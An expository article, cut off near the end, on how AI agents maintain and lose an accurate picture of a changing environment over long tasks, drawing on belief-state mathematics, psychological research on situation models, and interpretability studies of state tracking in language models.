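# How AI agents keep and lose a coherent picture of the world over long tasks

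## What an agent must keep track of, and what losing track means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Agents write software, look for faults in computer systems and play games. One continuous attempt at a task, called an episode, can take hundreds or thousands of steps. During that time the agent's surroundings change, partly because of its own actions. For example, files move, servers restart, and users revise their instructions. To act well at any step, the agent has to keep track of the current state of its surroundings, what it has already done, which facts depend on which others, and what the task is. Agents often lose track of these things and act on values that have long been out of date, repeat finished work, or stray from the task entirely. Researchers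 who study these failures borrow from the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty and the psychology of reading.

### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call, a few lines about the working environment and the user's request. The prompt is converted into tokens, whole numbers that index entries in the model's vocabulary. From these the model produces new tokens, which are converted back into text. The text is either a message to the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

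The model's parameters do not change between queries, so anything the agent needs to know about the current task must be in the prompt that the harness sends each time or be accessible through a tool. The harness adds new material only at the end of the prompt and leaves the earlier text unaltered, so that the provider can reuse computation it has already done. As a result, when the working directory changes during a conversation, Codex keeps the message giving the old directory and appends a new one in the same format. Only the order of the two messages shows which directory is current.

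A model's context is everything it receives for its next output, and the context window is the most it can take. According to *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, instructions, tool descriptions, tool results, images and the model's own output all count toward the limit. Recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens and some older ones have 200,000, but a long episode can fill either. Accuracy also falls as the context grows, which engineers call context rot.

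When space runs short, the harness has to remove something. It usually does this by compaction, which replaces part of the transcript (the full record of the episode so far) with a shorter summary. Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes options for choosing when to compact and for keeping the last few turns word for word while summarizing everything older. Developers can also write their own summary instructions if the default summary drops something a later turn needs. Such losses are hard to prevent because, as Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out, a detail's importance may become clear only later.

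A memory store keeps text outside the context, where the agent can write it and read it back. Anthropic's *Memory tool* provides a directory of files that the agent can view, create, edit, rename and delete. It comes with instructions for the agent to look through the directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context might vanish at any moment. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides the life of a memory into formation (what to save), evolution (how to merge it with earlier entries, settle conflicts and discard what is of little use) and retrieval (what to bring back for the next action). The agent's picture of the world can become false at any of these stages. The agent may save a guess as a fact, leave an old entry beside the new one, or retrieve the wrong one.

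### The world, the transcript and the working picture

When people talk about an agent's "memory" or "state", they often conflate the world, the transcript and the agent's working picture of the world. The world is the files, servers and database entries as they actually are at a given moment. The transcript is the chronological record of instructions, actions and observations. The working picture is the agent's estimate of present conditions, which it uses to choose its next action.

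In a January 2026 article on testing agents, Anthropic uses a flight-booking agent to show how a transcript can differ from the state of the world. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the booking succeeded only if the database contains a reservation. Hu and colleagues write a complete run as s₀, o₀, a₀, s₁, o₁, a₁ and so on, where each s is a state of the world, each o an observation and each a an action. The transcript is essentially this sequence without the states. The agent never receives the states, and a state can change without any observation showing it, as when a server crashes while the agent is editing a file.

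The difference between the transcript and the working picture is one of tense. A line from step 40 can be an accurate report of step 40 and false at step 400. The working picture has to be about now, which means that something must work it out from the history, and in the plain loop the model does this afresh at every query, often without writing the result down. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, press the point against most existing memory systems: however well a system selects and compresses past evidence, what it hands to the model is still a record of past evidence, with no guarantee of a consistent estimate of the present. (Psychologists call the corresponding picture in a human reader's mind a situation model.)

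### The belief state

Mathematics offers an exact version of what the working picture ought to be. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start from a robot in an office building. Its moves sometimes fail, and its sensors sometimes mistake one kind of corridor junction for another. The robot cannot know where it is, but it can assign a probability to every place where it might be. That assignment is its belief state:

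b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

Here s is one possible state of the world, s_t is the actual state at step t, and h_t is the history of actions and observations up to that step. So b_t(s) is the probability, given that history, that the world is in state s at step t. These probabilities add up to 1 over all possible states.

Suppose the agent takes action a and then observes o. Its new belief in each possible new state s' follows from the old belief state:

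b_{t+1}(s') ∝ O(o | s', a) Σ_s T(s' | s, a) b_t(s)

T(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s'. Σ_s adds up these probabilities over all the old states, each weighted by how probable that state was, to predict how likely the action is to have left the world in s'. O(o | s', a) is the probability of observing o if action a has led to s'. Multiplying the prediction by this probability shifts belief toward the states that make the observation likely. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side is calculated for every s' and each result is divided by their total to make the new beliefs add up to 1.

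Kaelbling and colleagues call a properly computed belief state a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that no further detail about past actions or observations would improve the estimate of the current state. An agent with such a belief state could discard its transcript as long as it kept its instructions.

Now take an agent that restarts a web server. There are two possible states, up and down. If a restart leaves the server up nine times in ten, whatever its condition before, the prediction step gives a belief of 0.9 that it is up. The agent then runs a health check, a short request that a working server should answer. The check fails with probability 0.1 if the server is up, because of a slow network perhaps, and with probability 0.8 if it is down. It fails. Checking does not alter the server, so only the observation term matters: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "up" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08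 for "down". Dividing 0.09 by the total of 0.17 gives about 0.53. A second check, independent of the first, fails as well. The products are now 0.053 and 0.376, and the belief that the server is up drops to about 0.12. (Independence matters here. If both checks failed because of the same mistyped address, the second one adds next to nothing.)

Suppose also that the agent wrote "server is up" in its notes straight after the restart, which was reasonable when the probability was 0.9. The note reads the same when the probability is 0.53 or 0.12, because it doesn't record how sure the agent was or what evidence it had. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a summary in ordinary prose collapses the whole distribution to a single point estimate. Its agents instead keep short, separate claims, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". Kaelbling and colleagues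 had already explained that knowing the most probable state is not enough, because an unsure agent should sometimes act to get information, by reading a map or asking for directions. At 0.53, another health check is well worth the small effort, but nothing in the note would prompt the agent to run one.

An agent working on a real software project cannot do this calculation exactly. Nobody could list the project's possible states, let alone specify T and O for them, and Kaelbling and colleagues counted the need to enumerate states as a weakness of their methods. The belief state still provides a standard of correct tracking, which makes it easier to distinguish the various ways an agent can go wrong.

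### Ways of losing track

Suppose the server hosts a shop's website, and the agent has to install a new version and confirm that a customer can log in. Before the restart, the site is available on port 8080 (a port is a numbered channel on the machine's network connection). After the restart, it is available on port 8081, and the restart command prints the new number.

The agent may never observe the change. If it ran the command in a way that hides the output, the number 8081 does not appear in the transcript, and the agent can learn it only by checking the server. In a retrieval failure, by contrast, the agent did see the number, but compaction left it out of the summary or it is in a memory file that the agent does not open.

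The agent may also have both numbers in its context and still send its request to 8080, the superseded value. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts this as state drift, which means acting on a stale or incomplete version of a fact when the current version is in the context. A less obvious form of drift is failing to recompute something that depends on the changed value. For example, the agent may use 8081 for its own requests but leave 8080 in the log-in test it wrote before the restart. In an example from the paper, a research project has 1,600 annotators and therefore needs five external ones. If the first figure changes, the second may be wrong even though no one has edited it.

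Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, find the same contrast in everyday conversation. When a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, only one attribute changes, the user's city of residence. The update is less direct when a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop planning bicycle trips even though the user has said nothing new about commuting, so it has to infer that the broken leg prevents cycling.

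An agent can hold contradictory beliefs. Its notes might list a server as up in one place and as awaiting a restart in another, and its next action then depends on which entry influences it more. Luo and colleagues describe a household robot whose records list a microwave as both open and closed, which makes it unclear whether the robot should open the door before putting a mug inside. An agent that assigns each state a probability of 0.5 has a coherent belief and a good reason to look, but one that records both states as certain has no such reason.

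An agent can lose track of its goal even when its picture of the world is right in every detail. For example, the agent might know the port and know that the site is running, but spend its remaining steps tidying the health-check script without ever testing the log-in. The belief state as defined above covers only the world, so an agent has to keep track of its task separately.

In a general breakdown, no single lost fact explains the agent's failure. The agent may restart the server for the twentieth time, stop calling tools, or produce text unrelated to the task. Luo and colleagues describe a milder condition, "belief trapping", in which an agent repeats ineffective actions, cycles through earlier states, or gathers information it doesn't need until its budget runs out.

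Many of these failures look alike from outside. A request to port 8080 goes unanswered whether the agent never saw the new number, lost it in a summary or had it in the context and ignored it. To tell which happened, an investigator has to find out where the new number was when the agent sent the request. One failure also leads to another. When the request goes unanswered, the agent writes a note that the server is down, and because of that note it restarts the server needlessly.

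### Why more room does not settle which statement is current

A larger context window helps with one of these failures, because it can keep facts that compaction would have dropped. It does not show which of two conflicting statements still holds. Trusting the later one is a fair rule of thumb, but it can fail. Suppose the agent runs a third check after the two failed ones, and it passes. A server that is down still passes one check in five, so the probability that the server is up rises only from 0.12 to about 0.39. An agent that relied on the latest result alone would conclude that the server is up, and would probably be wrong. In the cases that Chao and colleagues built, the new statement does not mention the old one, and models often retrieved the update but failed to act on it.

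In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how obsolete statements affect two small open Qwen models. The models answered questions from numbered statements and were told that, when two conflicted, the higher-numbered one replaced the lower. When the researchers raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was always included. The researchers then kept the number of statements at four and replaced an unrelated one with the obsolete version of the fact in question. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74 correct answers out of 74 to 33, and the larger Qwen3-14B fell from 74 to 65, with both models giving the obsolete answer in every new error.

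Prior knowledge may explain some of this effect. The updates in the test are fictitious (Thomas Kyd replaces Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the obsolete answer is often the one a model learned in training, and the experiment cannot separate the influence of training from that of the obsolete statement. The larger model was also affected far less, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in the much stronger models that now run as agents. But an obsolete statement did more damage than an unrelated one in both models, and if the harness only adds to a transcript, obsolete statements will accumulate as the world changes.

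## How people build and update situation models when they read

A person reading a novel has a problem much like an agent's, because the sentences come one at a time and a later one can make an earlier one out of date without referring to it. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how readers handle this, mostly by timing them as they read and testing what they remember. The results show which facts remain easy to recall as a story moves on. They also show that people can keep relying on a claim in their reasoning after learning that it is false.

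### Wording, propositions and situations

When people understand a text, they build a situation model, which is a mental representation of the events the text describes. Many psychologists once thought that understanding meant building a representation of the text itself. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) traces the end of this view to two 1983 books, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Van Dijk and Kintsch separated three levels of representation, which *Situation model updating in young and older adults* (Hoeben Mannaert and Dijkstra, 2019) summarizes. The surface form is the exact words and syntax. The text base holds the ideas those words express, as propositions. For example, *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension* (Nguyen, 2024) writes "a dog chases a cat" as chase(dog, cat).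 The third level, the situation model, includes much that the text doesn't state, such as that the cat is running and the dog is behind it.

An experiment from 1972, which Zwaan and Radvansky recount, shows that people can remember the situation a sentence describes but forget its exact wording. Bransford, Barclay and Franks told listeners that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. In a later test, many listeners wrongly "recognized" a version in which the fish swam beneath *it*, meaning the log. Listeners who heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made this mistake. The wording changes by one pronoun in both cases, but if the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so the two versions describe the same situation.

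### Five dimensions and a running model

Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed the event-indexing model in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995) to describe what a situation model contains. Its units are events, which readers connect in memory along five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, causation and intention (the goal an event serves). An event is easy to take in when it matches the story so far on these dimensions, and each dimension that changes makes it harder.

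Two kinds of evidence support this. When people judged which verbs from a story belonged together, the chance that they linked two verbs rose almost linearly with the number of dimensions the two events shared. Reading times gave partial support. Readers slowed down at a jump in time or a break in the chain of causes, and they slowed more when both occurred together than at either alone.

Zwaan and Radvansky distinguish three models. The current model represents the clause someone is reading at time t_n, and the integrated model combines everything from t_1 to t_{n−1}. The complete model is what remains in long-term memory after the last sentence. Their example is a short story about a student named Peter. He takes the elevator to the fifth floor and goes to talk to his professor, anxious to hear what the professor thought of his draft. He knocks on the office door, and the professor looks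 up.

The reader uses the first sentence to build a current model containing a token, or mental placeholder, for a man called Peter, who is in a building at some time in the past. As the reader moves on, this becomes the integrated model. The reader takes "he" in the second sentence to be Peter, the only person in the model. No phrase marks a change of place or time, so the reader assumes both continue. The reader then gives Peter a goal, adds a token for the professor, and probably infers that Peter is a student. At the end, the reader adds a causal link from the knock to the professor's glance, although the text doesn't state one.

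Readers build and update situation models through four processes. Construction builds the current model, and updating joins it to the integrated model. Retrieval brings back parts of the integrated or complete model from long-term memory. Foregrounding keeps important parts easy to retrieve by holding cues to them in working memory, which is too small to hold the whole story. For time, readers keep a cue to the most recent event, and for intention, to any unmet goal, however old. If Peter is on his way to see a professor and stops to chat with another student outside the elevator, the reader keeps the visit in mind until he makes it or changes his plans. Experiments support this, since readers respond faster to information about a character's failed goals than about completed ones, and completed goals still have an advantage over neutral details.

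The event-indexing model specifies much less than the belief state of Kaelbling and colleagues. It predicts how hard an update will be but has no rule for working out what the updated picture should contain. Zwaan and Radvansky acknowledge that it does not encode the order of events or the direction of a cause. It also treats the five dimensions as independent, which they are not. For example, someone who reads that John fell and then that he stepped on a banana peel uses knowledge of causes to infer that he stepped on the peel first.

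### What stays within reach

If readers follow the situation more than the text, how quickly they can recall an object should depend on where the object is in the scene described. Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987) tested this with pairs of stories that differed in one verb. In one version John put on his sweatshirt before going jogging, and in the other he took it off. Two sentences later, the word "sweatshirt" appeared and readers had to say whether it had occurred in the story. They answered more slowly if John had left the sweatshirt behind, even though the word was equally far back in the text. In another experiment, readers were also slower to read a later sentence that referred to the sweatshirt if he had left it behind.

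In Morrow, Greenspan and Bower (1987), participants memorized a map of a building and the objects in it, then read about a character moving from room to room. The experimenters sometimes interrupted with the names of two objects and asked whether both were in the same room. Readers answered fastest when the objects were in the character's current room. They were slower for objects in the room the character had just left, and for objects in a room the character must have walked through but the text did not mention. In a follow-up two years later, readers responded faster to objects in a room the character was only thinking about than to objects in other rooms.

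These readers had studied a map, however, and the task required them to use it. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that people track locations of their own accord. According to Levine and Klin, readers may record each change of place as soon as they read about it, or they may work out a character's location only when a later sentence would make no sense without it. Relevance seems to matter a great deal. In a 1996 study, readers recognized the word "pushpin" faster if the pin lay where the heroine might step on it.

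There is stronger evidence that readers track time without being prompted. Carreiras and colleagues (1997) wrote stories about a woman who either works as an economist now or used to. Readers recognized the word "economist" faster when it was her present job, whether the test came one, two or three sentences later. So readers can keep a past fact less accessible in mind than a current one, at least when the text labels it as past from the start.

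Eye movements give the most direct view of a changing situation model. Altmann and Kamide (2009), in *Discourse-mediation of the mapping between language and the visual world*, showed 32 students pictures such as one of a woman, an empty table, and a wine glass and bottle on the floor. The students heard either that the woman would put the glass on the table or that she was too lazy to do so, and then that she would pick up the bottle and pour the wine carefully into the glass. The picture stayed the same throughout. While listening to "the wine carefully into", students glanced at the table on 29% of trials if they had heard that the woman would move the glass there, against 13% if they had heard that she would not. They had updated the glass's location in their minds, but even then they looked more often at the pictured glass on the floor, on 44% of trials.

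Altmann and Kamide suspected that the two positions were competing and that the visible one had the advantage. In a second experiment, 34 students saw each picture for five seconds, then heard the sentences while looking at a blank screen. They no longer showed an overall preference for the glass's old position. They looked towards where the table had been if the woman was going to put the glass there, and otherwise towards where the glass had been. The sentences concerned the future, so the picture was not strictly out of date and the students had reason to keep both positions in mind. Still, they favoured the described position only after the experimenters had removed the picture.

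### Facts that outlive their correction

Richter and Singer (2017) list several things that force readers to update their situation model: a phrase such as "three days later", an action that conflicts with a character's earlier description, and a news report that retracts an earlier one. Albrecht and O'Brien had studied such conflicts using stories like one in which a vegetarian orders a hamburger several sentences after a mention of her diet. Readers slowed down at the order, so they must have kept the diet in their model of her.

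When Zwaan and Radvansky wrote their review, they knew of no research on what happens when a character's traits change. O'Brien, Rizzella and colleagues published such a study the same year, *Updating a Situation Model* (1998). In some versions of their stories, the text made clear that the old description no longer applied by the time the character acted against it. Readers understood that the character could now order a hamburger, but the outdated description still slowed them down, though less than an outright contradiction did.

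One explanation is the resonance model, which O'Brien helped to develop. As Nguyen describes it, whatever a person is reading sends a continuous signal to long-term memory, and stored traces respond according to how many features they share with it. A hamburger order shares many features with a stored fact about diet. The match doesn't depend on whether the fact is still true, so an outdated fact can come to mind anyway, and the reader has to deal with it afterward.

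Storing one thing in several situations slows retrieval even when no fact is out of date. In experiments by Radvansky and colleagues, people memorized sentences that put objects in places, such as a potted palm in a hotel, a potted palm in a museum, and a pay phone in the museum. They were slower to confirm facts about an object they had learned was in several places. Learning that several objects were in one place did not slow them down, presumably because a single situation model could hold them all.

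In these studies, outdated facts only delayed readers, but Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that such facts could also change people's conclusions. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes their method. American students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty before the fire. The other group read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the reports about equally well, but students who had read the false message referred to it more often when they explained the fire. The gap between the groups was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Laurent and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the study online with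 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each question.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) gave their control group a message saying that a closet reportedly containing paint and gas cylinders had been empty. This group read the claim only as part of its denial, but referred to paint and gas as often as the group that had first read it as fact. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that exposure to the idea was enough to prompt these references. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction may have worked, since some people would think of flammable materials anyway, and the data fit both explanations.

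People might keep relying on a withdrawn fact because they drew conclusions from it before the correction and fail to track them all down, or because they later return to the fact itself and reason from it again. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested these explanations with 64 students who read a series of 13 messages. The fifth message said that paint and gas cylinders were in the closet. Some students read the correction in the sixth message, and others in the twelfth. If old conclusions were the whole problem, the students corrected immediately should have relied less on the paint and gas, because they had almost no time to draw conclusions first. They relied on them just as much. With only about twenty students in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that people use the discredited fact afresh even after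 reading a correction.

In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), participants who received a detailed explanation of the effect beforehand relied less on outdated information, but still relied on it somewhat. The effect occurs even in people who remember the retraction well.

### Where one event ends and the next begins

Readers and onlookers also have to decide when to revise their situation models. Event segmentation theory is an account of how people find the points where one event ends and the next begins. Radvansky and Zacks (2011), in *Event Perception*, explain it with the example of a morning at the office, in which someone checks the mail, talks to a colleague, walks down the hall to the lounge and pours a cup of coffee. Different people divide such a stream of activity into events at much the same points.

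The theory assumes that people constantly predict what will happen next using an event model, the equivalent of a situation model for live experience as well as text. The event model has to be stable to be useful. While a person is checking the mail, for example, it must keep track of the mailbox even if a colleague bends down and hides it from view. The theory therefore proposes that the mind shields the model from most sensory input. When the person walks to the lounge, the objects and people around them change, and their predictions start to fail. The jump in prediction error marks a boundary between events. It briefly opens the model to new information, and the mind builds a replacement from what it now perceives and what it knows about such places. Prediction error then falls, and the mind shields the new model again. Without this update, Radvansky and Zacks write, a person with the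 mailroom still in mind might mistake a drawer of silverware for a mail slot.

In the theory, people keep several event models at once, each on a different timescale. A brief surprise may end the model for "pouring the milk", but the model for "getting coffee" ends only after a longer run of failed predictions.

There is good evidence that people find it harder to recall information from before an event boundary. Swallow, Zacks and Abrams interrupted film clips to ask viewers about objects that had last appeared exactly five seconds earlier. Viewers found the objects much harder to remember if a new event had begun in those five seconds. In written stories, a jump of an hour can have a similar effect. Zwaan (1996) varied a single phrase so that the next event came a moment, an hour or a day later. Readers were slower to recognize words from before the jump if it lasted an hour or a day. There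 was no reliable difference between those two, even though the reception in the story would still have been going on an hour later. The evidence that prediction error triggers the new model is less direct. Places, people and goals tend to change at the same points where prediction becomes difficult, so a reader who simply monitored those changes would often find the same boundaries.

Psychologists disagree about how readers update a situation model when the situation changes. In the event-indexing model, as Hoeben Mannaert and Dijkstra describe it, readers update incrementally, revising the dimension that has changed and keeping the rest. In event segmentation theory, they mostly replace the whole model with a new one. Kurby and Zacks (2012) looked for both kinds of updating in *Starting from scratch and building brick by brick in comprehension*. Their participants typed their thoughts after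 each clause of a story and also marked where one event ended and another began. They were more likely to mention characters, objects, places and times when these had just changed, which suggests incremental updating. They were also more likely to mention characters, times, causes and goals at event boundaries, as they would if they were building a new model. Kurby and Zacks concluded that neither theory is sufficient by itself. However, typed thoughts are only indirect evidence of updating, since readers may revise a detail without mentioning it.

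The two accounts are also hard to tell apart in principle. Radvansky and Zacks point out that a person who keeps replacing small, short-lived event models inside a larger one would look very much like a person making continuous small revisions. They list four operations that a full theory might need: creating a model, adding to it (as when a reader learns that George, who is sitting on a park bench, is wearing green overalls), transforming it when a character adopts a new goal, and blending two models that turn out to describe the same event. As of 2011, almost no research had tested when people use each operation. Agent designers face a similar choice, since a harness can either rewrite a summary from scratch or edit single entries in a standing record.

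Researchers now use the concept of situation models well beyond the study of reading. Zwaan's 2025 review, *From Words to Worlds*, covers 25 years of work on grounded cognition (the idea that understanding draws on the same systems as perception and action), learning from several texts at once, films and comics, and everyday events. The concept remains important in all four areas.

### Five predictions for agents

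The psychologists' findings are about people, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. Extending them this way gives five predictions, some better supported than others.

The effort of taking in a sentence depends on how many dimensions of the situation it changes, and readers lose access to recent details when they cross an event boundary. An agent's errors should therefore cluster where its situation changes, more than they grow with the length of the episode. An agent that reads two hundred log files in an unchanging folder should make fewer errors than one that restarts a server, moves a project and receives revised instructions within fifty steps. If context rot were the main cause of errors, the agent in the longer episode would make more of them. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by adding text that changes nothing, and then adding changes while holding the amount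 of text constant. If the filler causes as many errors as the changes do, the prediction is wrong.

Superseded facts will probably keep interfering even when the agent can state the current value on request. This prediction has the strongest support from human studies. O'Brien and colleagues found that outdated facts slowed readers down, and students in the warehouse studies blamed the paint for the fire even though they knew the closet was empty. Poikarayil and colleagues found similar interference in two Qwen models, which gave wrong answers when obsolete statements were present. But those models had to answer a direct question about the fact. The warehouse studies suggest a harder test, which is to ask the agent which port the server now uses and, if it answers correctly, check which port it puts in its next command.

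When a fact changes, the values that depend on it should go stale in the agent's picture before the fact itself does, as when the agent's log-in test still uses the old port number. Human studies give only limited support for this prediction. In Johnson and Seifert's work, misinformation influenced students as much after an early correction as after a late one, so failure to trace old conclusions cannot fully explain their errors. The main reason for the prediction is that revising a dependent value takes an extra inference, and often nothing in the new observation prompts the agent to make it.

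Summaries cut at event boundaries should preserve more of what an agent needs than summaries cut at fixed lengths. A harness that compacts whenever the token count passes a threshold may do so halfway through a restart, when the agent has given the command but has not yet seen the new port. After the agent has checked the result, a single line can record the outcome. Some memory systems for agents already divide the history at event boundaries. Even a well-placed cut can lose information, since viewers in the film experiment found recent objects harder to recall after crossing a boundary. Zwaan and Radvansky's account of foregrounding suggests that a summary should keep, above all, any goal the agent has not yet met.

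An explicit record of the current situation should help an agent by giving it something like the integrated model that a reader carries from one sentence to the next. The closest human evidence comes from Glenberg and Langston (1992), who gave people descriptions of four-step procedures in which the two middle steps were to happen at the same time, though the text had to mention one of them first. Readers who also saw a picture with the two steps side by side tended to remember the procedure as it was meant to be carried out, while those whose picture showed the steps one after the other tended to remember the order of the text. A display of the situation can thus correct for the order in which information arrives, but only if it is accurate, so an agent with a false entry in its record might do worse than one with no record.

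### Where readers and agents differ

Readers soon forget the exact wording of a text. Zwaan demonstrated this in 1994 by giving people the same passages and telling half of them that they were newspaper articles and the other half that they were literature. Radvansky and Zacks report the scores as d′, which measures how well people tell true test items from false ones, with zero meaning guessing. The "newspaper" readers scored −0.05 for exact wording and 0.66 for the situation, so they remembered the events fairly well but showed no memory of the wording on the test. The "literature" readers scored 0.27 for wording and 0.14 for the situation.

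A language model receives every word of its context again at each query. It can recover an exact port number from hundreds of steps back, which a human reader could not do without turning back. But if the port has since changed, the old number is also still there, just as legible. Forgetting gives people some help with this. Hoeben Mannaert and Dijkstra cite an experiment in which, when readers learned that an object had changed shape, the old shape faded from mind as the new one became active. Nothing in a transcript fades, so an agent is more like the students in Altmann and Kamide's first experiment, who could see the glass on the floor the whole time. Compaction may sometimes help as removing the picture did, by taking the outdated state out of view.

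Readers also don't act on the world they read about. If a reader misremembers where a glass is, the story doesn't change. An agent that wrongly believes a server is down may restart it, which interrupts a working website and adds a new event for the agent to track. The agent can also run a health check to test its belief, while a reader has to wait for the author to say more. Research on everyday events is a little closer to the agent's situation, because someone fetching coffee acts as well as watches. But Radvansky and Zacks note that some researchers have simply assumed that models built from language share most of their properties with models built from experience.

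Authors also help their readers by writing "an hour later", introducing the main character by name, and leaving out most of what doesn't matter. Zwaan and Radvansky treat language as a set of instructions for building a situation model. The output of a command contains few such instructions. A single changed digit may sit among a thousand unchanged lines, and no author chose those lines with a reader in mind. Agents might therefore miss changes that a reader of a story would notice.

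Finally, most of the human experiments measured delays of a fraction of a second in people who went on to understand the text. Slow reading can even be a sign of success, because it can show that the reader has noticed a change and is dealing with it. The failures that matter in an agent are wrong actions. Reading times can suggest where in an episode these are likely, but not how often they will occur.

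## Whether language models track the state of a situation internally

Readers who learn that Peter has taken the elevator to the fifth floor keep that in mind as they read on. A language model may similarly update an internal picture of the situation as it processes a text, or it may keep only the separate statements and work out the current state when a question or an action requires it. If a port number changes during an agent's task, a model with a running picture could record the new number and ignore the old one, whereas a model that works out the state on demand would have to sort the new number from the old every time it needed one.

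Correct answers don't reveal which of these a model does. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave people and models short stories about someone tidying a room. People correctly named an object's final place 87% of the time when the story had one object, but 65% of the time when it had three that moved about. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no reliable difference. This fits the prediction that errors increase with changes in the situation more than with the length of the text, though the stories were only a few sentences long. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, made almost no mistakes. Researchers have to look inside models to find out how they do this.

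### Reading and changing a model's activity

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information to a token from earlier ones. Any internal picture of the situation has to be in the activations.

In probing, researchers train a small separate program to read a fact from the model's activations. For example, they run the model on thousands of texts about objects in boxes, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to name the box that holds the apple. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain that information. But easy cases can inflate the score. Drożdż and Heilbron recount that an influential 2021 study read object states from a model's activations, but later work found that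 most of the probe's accuracy came from trivial cases. A probe may also find information that the model never uses.

Causal intervention tests whether a model uses the information it holds about a situation. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one detail, such as whether a box contains a sock or a cup. They then copy some of the activations from the "sock" run into the "cup" run. If the model now answers "sock", those activations affect its answer.

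In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) applied this method to ALBERT, a small model by today's standards. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but if the last word is "available", "he" is George. Grammar doesn't settle this, so the model needs some knowledge of what happens when people make calls. The researchers swapped activations between the two versions, one word at a time. In the early layers, swapping the last word's activations reversed the model's choice. In later layers, swaps at other words, including "tried to call" and the two names, also had an effect. When grammar alone settled who the pronoun meant, information moved more directly from the verb to the pronoun.

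The separate routes suggest that ALBERT combined the last word with the event described earlier in the sentence. But ALBERT chose correctly in both versions of only 31.5% of sentence pairs, compared with 94.1% for people. Yamakoshi and colleagues claimed only that a language model can behave as if it had a situation model for this task, which is a much weaker claim than that it builds the kind people do. Each test sentence also describes a single event, so ALBERT had no changes to follow.

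### Three cups and a ball

A shell game is a simple test of tracking changes. Three cups stand in a row with a ball under the red one, and someone swaps two cups at a time.

| Positions swapped | Cups, left to right | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | red, green, blue | left |
| left and middle | green, red, blue | middle |
| middle and right | green, blue, red | right |
| left and right | red, blue, green | left |
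| left and middle | blue, red, green | middle |

The obvious method is to follow the ball one swap at a time, which takes four steps in sequence. Another is to combine neighbouring swaps before working out where the ball is. Together, the first two swaps send a cup on the left to the right, one in the middle to the left, and one on the right to the middle. The last two happen to have the same effect. Applying this rule twice moves the ball from the left to the right, and then to the middle, which is correct. Because a model can combine both pairs at the same time, four swaps take two rounds of work and a thousand take ten.

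Counting the swaps is also a quick way to narrow down the answer, though it doesn't locate the ball. The cups can stand in six orders, but an even number of swaps can produce only three of them: red-green-blue, green-blue-red and blue-red-green.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small transformers to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. The number of orders completed would grow steadily from layer to layer if a model worked step by step, and would about double with each layer if it combined neighbouring rearrangements. Both probes and interventions showed the doubling pattern. Some models used the combining method alone, and others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even. The researchers found no evidence that any model updated the order step by step. For most of the computation, a model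 represented how a stretch of rearrangements would change any starting order, and it reached the actual order only at the end.

The models answered almost perfectly on sequences up to about the length of those in their training, then became much less accurate beyond a certain point. Models that used only the combining method generally coped with longer sequences. The method a model learned could depend on arbitrary factors such as the order of its training examples. A model can therefore pass every test at one length and fail at a somewhat greater one, and two models with the same scores on short sequences can fail at different lengths. However, Li and colleagues trained these models specifically for the task, and left open whether models use the same methods to follow situations described in ordinary language.

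### Working out the state when asked

Two 2026 studies examined general-purpose models reading English sentences, and both found that the models mostly work out the state when asked.

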